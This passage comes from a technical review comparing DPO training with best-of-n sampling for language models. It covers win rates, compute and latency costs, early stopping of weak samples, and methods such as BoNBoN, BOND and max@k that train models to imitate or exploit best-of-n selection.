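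DPO's optimal policy weights the reference model's responses in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, and best-of-$n$ weights them in proportion to $u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is a response's percentile among the reference model's responses. DPO's weights depend on the size of the rewards, while best-of-$n$'s weights, like the win rate, depend only on their order, so best-of-$n$ achieves a higher win rate for the same KL divergence from the reference model. It falls furthest below the highest possible win rate at $n=2$, where it wins 66.7% of comparisons and the best policy with the same KL divergence would win about 67.6%.

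Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. DPO could match the win rates of their own method, described below, but the models that did so drifted much further, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well. Best-of-8 kept responses close to their original length.

Best-of-$n$ looks stronger here than in the original DPO paper, partly because the same reward model labelled the training pairs, ranked the eight samples and judged the results. Its errors counted as true preferences, so the experiment cannot detect overoptimisation, though it measures drift well.

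Theoretical results also depend on the measure used. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) criticise earlier analyses for judging best-of-$n$ by expected true reward, and prove that prior approaches are suboptimal in win rate. But win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally, so it is a poor measure where rare bad responses cause most of the harm.

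### Selection on top of training

It is less clear how much selection adds once training has improved the model. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) offers indirect evidence from three models, comparing the best of 3,840 samples with the best of 120 from the same model. The best of 3,840 had a length-adjusted win rate of 77.2% for Mistral-7B and 57.9% for Llama-3-8B, but only 54.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training. The comparison doesn't measure the gain from the first 120 samples, which is usually most of the total.

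Training can reduce the benefit of drawing many samples. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. On CodeContests, the chance that a single sample was fully correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model's responses were less varied, so some rare correct solutions almost disappeared. If DPO has a similar effect, best-of-$n$ from the reference model could outperform best-of-$n$ from the DPO model at large $n$.

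Which approach works better may also depend on the scorer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-$n$, but can produce a worse policy in reinforcement learning than a less accurate reward model does.

#### Missing comparisons

No published study appears to test all four arrangements with the same starting model, prompts and independent judge. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes close to one part of this by comparing DPO models on the highest reward among eight samples from each. One version of DPO training beat another on 52.4% of prompts in one comparison and 54.1% in a second. But the same scorer both selects the responses and decides the winner, so the result may not reflect true quality.

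Research on image generators is further ahead. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) expresses the value of a trained model as a number of samples from the base model. It uses one model to pick images and a different one to judge them, adds human labels, and counts the prompts that only the trained model or only the base model can solve. The same design would suit DPO. The paper also describes a concurrent study, which found that the gains from reinforcement learning shrink or reverse at large $n$.

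The most important gap is the lack of a test that uses the implicit reward to choose among the DPO model's own samples. The mathematics tests described earlier used it to choose among solutions by the reference model or by other models, and Zhou and Li also used responses from other language models. A direct test would train an implicit and an explicit scorer on the same pairs, then use each to choose among the DPO model's samples.

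One reason to expect the implicit reward to do worse in that test is that it shares the policy's errors. If DPO training wrongly made some kind of response more probable, the policy produces it more often and the implicit reward also scores it higher. An explicit scorer trained on the same pairs will share some of these errors, but probably not all.

### Counting operations

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. One 500-token response from a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 8 trillion operations, ignoring the prompt. Taking this as one unit, best-of-$n$ with an explicit reward model costs

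$$n\left(1+\frac{S}{P}\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the generator and $S$ the number in the scorer. The table gives the cost for $n=16$.

| Arrangement | Generating | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from the DPO model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-16, explicit scorer with 8 billion parameters | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Best-of-16, explicit scorer with 1 billion parameters | 16 | 2 | 18 |
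| Best-of-16 from the DPO model, implicit reward | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Best-of-16 from another 8-billion-parameter model, implicit reward | 16 | 32 | 48 |

The explicit scorer takes the same compute whether the reference model or the DPO model generates the responses. The implicit reward needs each response's probability under both models. If the DPO model generated the responses and the system saved their log-probabilities, only the reference model still has to be run on them, whereas responses from a third model have to be run through both. The saved log-probabilities must be the values before temperature scaling, because sampling at a temperature other than 1 changes them.

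Using the implicit reward avoids training a separate scorer, but it takes no less compute to run than an explicit scorer of the same size. A small explicit scorer takes much less, so most of the total compute then goes to generating the responses.

### Time and memory

Reading and writing a token take the same number of operations, but writing takes longer. A model has to write tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, and the processor loads all the model's parameters from memory for each one. A scorer already has the whole response, so it can process all the tokens together and load the parameters far fewer times.

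Suppose a graphics processor (GPU) can read 3 terabytes a second from memory and carry out 400 trillion operations a second. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, so each step takes at least 5.3 milliseconds and 500 steps take about 2.7 seconds. Scoring 16 responses with a model of the same size requires 128 trillion operations, or about 0.3 seconds.

Generating 16 responses in parallel also takes about 2.7 seconds, because all 16 share each loading of the parameters. Best-of-16 would then take about 3 seconds in total, only slightly longer than a single sample, despite using 32 times as many operations.

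This works only if the GPU would otherwise be underused. A busy service already processes many users' requests together, so 15 extra samples take up capacity that other users need. In that case, the operation count is a better guide to how much capacity the samples use.

Memory also limits how many responses a GPU can generate at once. The GPU stores intermediate results for every token so that later steps can reuse them, and the space needed grows with the number and length of the responses. Sun and colleagues could generate at most 120 responses at once on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Generating 480 took either four GPUs or four times as long. The scorer also needs memory, as does the reference model when the implicit reward is used for scoring.

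Users may notice the delay more than these figures suggest. A chatbot can show a single response as the model writes it, but with best-of-$n$ the user sees nothing until the last response is finished and scored. Users may accept the wait for harder requests. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "Pro" tiers of chat models often use related techniques.

### When training pays for itself

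DPO takes a lot of compute upfront, while best-of-$n$ takes extra compute for every query. If one DPO sample is as good as best-of-$n$ from the reference model, the number of queries determines which method uses less compute overall.

Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it. For a preference pair with two 500-token responses, training the policy costs 6 units, and running the reference model on both responses costs another 2. One pass through $D$ pairs therefore costs $8D$ units. Each query then saves the cost of best-of-$n$ minus the one sample that DPO still needs, so training breaks even after

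$$Q=\frac{8D}{n(1+S/P)-1}$$

queries. With 60,000 pairs and $n=16$, that is about 15,500 queries if the explicit scorer has 8 billion parameters and 28,200 if it has 1 billion. A service with a million queries a day would pass the first figure in under half an hour.

This assumes that a suitable explicit scorer already exists. Training one with 8 billion parameters on the same pairs would take 6 units per pair. DPO would then need only 2 more units per pair than the scorer, and the break-even point would fall to about 3,900 queries. Ten DPO runs to find good settings would raise the original break-even point to about 155,000 queries.

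For a widely used chatbot, training is clearly cheaper. Best-of-$n$ makes more sense for a few thousand difficult queries, for a model that the developer can't train, or when selection gives better quality than a single sample from a trained model can match.

### Stopping weak samples early

Best-of-$n$ finishes every response, including those that start badly. Speculative Rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, drops them partway through. It works as follows:

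1. Start many more responses than the GPU could finish, often thousands.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished responses with the reward model.
3. Drop a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half.
4. Continue with the rest, repeating the last two steps whenever memory fills up.
5. Return the finished response with the highest score.

The method relies on early scores predicting final ones. When a prompt asked for help hacking into a bank account, one response began with a refusal and another with the first steps of an answer. The first response's score rose from 2.92 early on to 8.19 at the end, and the second's rose from −1.88 to −0.50. In a test with 1,000 responses to a prompt, about 85.5% of the tokens would have been saved by stopping every response whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's score at that point. This is an ideal figure, since nobody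 knows the eventual winner's early score in advance.

With Llama-3-8B and a Mistral-based reward model, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-$n$ needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, with a similar delay. The comparison somewhat favours Speculative Rejection, because Sun and colleagues ran it on their own efficient system but ran best-of-$n$ with a library's standard generation function.

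Speculative Rejection did not reduce quality overall. Its length-adjusted win rates against the best of 120 were 73.3% with Mistral-7B, 77.9% with Llama-3-8B and 58.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It beat the best of 3,840 with both Llama models but not with Mistral. The 20-point lead with Llama-3-8B is surprising for a method meant to approximate best-of-$n$. Perhaps responses that have to score well at several lengths are less likely to be selected because of a single scoring error.

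These savings are for hundreds or thousands of samples. Sixteen responses would never fill the GPU's memory, so the method as designed would drop none of them. A developer could instead choose a stopping point by hand, for example by generating the first 125 tokens of each of 16 responses, scoring them and finishing only the best four. This would take 7 units for generation and 8 for scoring with the 8-billion-parameter scorer, or 15 instead of 32, but it could discard a response that starts weakly and ends well.

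The implicit reward might suit early stopping, because its running total estimates how well a partial response could end. Sun and colleagues tested explicit reward models and average token probability, but not the implicit reward.

### Varying the number of samples

Easy prompts need fewer samples than hard ones. If a checker can recognise a correct response, the system can stop at the first one. When each sample is correct with probability $p$, the expected number of samples, up to a limit of $n$, is

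$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}.$$

With a limit of 16, the expected number of samples is about 2 when $p=0.5$ and 11.2 when $p=0.05$. If half the prompts are of each kind, the average is 6.6, which is 59% fewer than always drawing 16, with no loss of accuracy. But drawing one sample at a time could take 16 times as long as drawing them all in parallel. Batches of four would raise the average to about 8.2 samples but limit the delay to four rounds.

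Without a checker, the system needs an acceptance threshold like Rho and Lee's, which cut the time taken by about 22% in their film-review test. They ran a very small model on a single small GPU, so the saving may differ for larger models.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Another option is to pay for the sampling once, during training. The model learns to produce in one sample what best-of-$n$ would have selected.

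The BoNBoN method does this with the best and worst of $n$ samples per prompt. Averaged over many prompts, the best-of-$n$ weights $u^{n-1}$ increase the best response's log-probability lead over the worst by

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k .$$

For $n=8$, the increase is about 18.1 units. One part of the BoNBoN loss has the same form as the IPO loss and trains the model towards this margin.

A target margin alone does not prevent likelihood displacement, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The loss therefore has a second part, which trains the model directly on the best response. Each part alone did worse than the combination, and training only on the best responses barely improved the model.

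In Gui and colleagues' dialogue example, the BoNBoN model had a win rate of about 85% with one sample, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. As in their other results, the same reward model chose the training responses and judged the outcome. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), which covers BoNBoN for code generation, classifies it as needing no reward model, which is misleading because something has to rank the samples.

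The preparation takes more compute than DPO on existing pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter scorer and $n=8$, generating and scoring take 16 units per prompt and training takes 6. For 60,000 prompts, the method would use less total compute than best-of-8 after about 88,000 queries.

#### BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, reach the same goal with reinforcement learning. They show that the best-of-$n$ distribution is essentially the optimal policy when the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile and the KL penalty is $\beta=1/(n-1)$. A response at the 99th percentile has a reward of −0.01, one at the median −0.69 and one at the 1st percentile −4.6. The reward therefore discourages bad responses more than it encourages exceptional ones.

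Imitating a large $n$ directly would require many samples per prompt. BOND instead imitates best-of-2 repeatedly, each time starting from the improved model. Four perfect rounds would equal best-of-16, since each round doubles the effective $n$.

The practical version, J-BOND, draws one sample per prompt from the current policy and two from a slowly updated copy called the anchor. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor sample, and penalises the policy's own sample by $\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor samples. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\log 2$, the same as the percentile formula gives.

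With Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at all four penalty strengths tested. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. The Gemma experiments do not compare J-BOND with DPO. Because the effective $n$ keeps growing, a developer has to stop training before overoptimisation sets in.

#### Why selected responses make good training data

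A developer can also run ordinary DPO on pairs built from the best of several responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to sort the responses into five quality levels. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen one from "low" to "best" raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, worsening the rejected one from "high" to "worst" raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

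Drawing more training samples therefore helps mainly by finding a better response to imitate. Pan and colleagues reached 35.8% by fine-tuning on the best responses alone, whereas Gui and colleagues gained little from doing so. This is probably because many of Pan and colleagues' responses came from other models, while Gui and colleagues' model learned only from its own samples.

### Training a model for use with best-of-n

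If a developer plans to use best-of-$n$, the model that writes the best single response may not be the best choice, because a model with more varied responses could be worse on average but produce a better top response among $n$ samples. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) trains models for a specified way of using several samples, whereas BoNBoN trains a model to give only one response.

Bagirov and colleagues do this for best-of-$n$ by maximising *max@k*, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples. During training, they credit each response with the maximum reward of every group of $k$ samples that contains it. Suppose four samples have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and $k=2$. Their credits are 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50, with an average of 0.35. The response with a reward of 0.5 has an above-average reward, so ordinary training would make it more probable. Its max@2 credit is slightly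 below average, because a better sample often makes it redundant.

The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO using the same number of updates per batch. Each figure is the average share of tests passed, for one sample or for the best of 128.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, one sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 | CodeContests, one sample | CodeContests, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 59.8% | 31.7% | 71.0% |
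| GRPO, one pass through the data | 34.3% | 60.8% | 40.1% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, four passes | 34.7% | 62.7% | 40.4% | 70.3% |
| max@k, one pass | 33.8% | 61.6% | 37.0% | 71.8% |

After one pass, max@k training gave a slightly better best-of-128 result than GRPO on both benchmarks, but a slightly worse single-sample result. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary GRPO did better still. The largest improvement was on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, where the best-of-128 result rose from 61.9% without training to 71.0%.

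These results depend on being able to use the grading tests to choose the best sample. With a learned scorer, greater variety could also increase the chance of finding a response that the scorer overrates.
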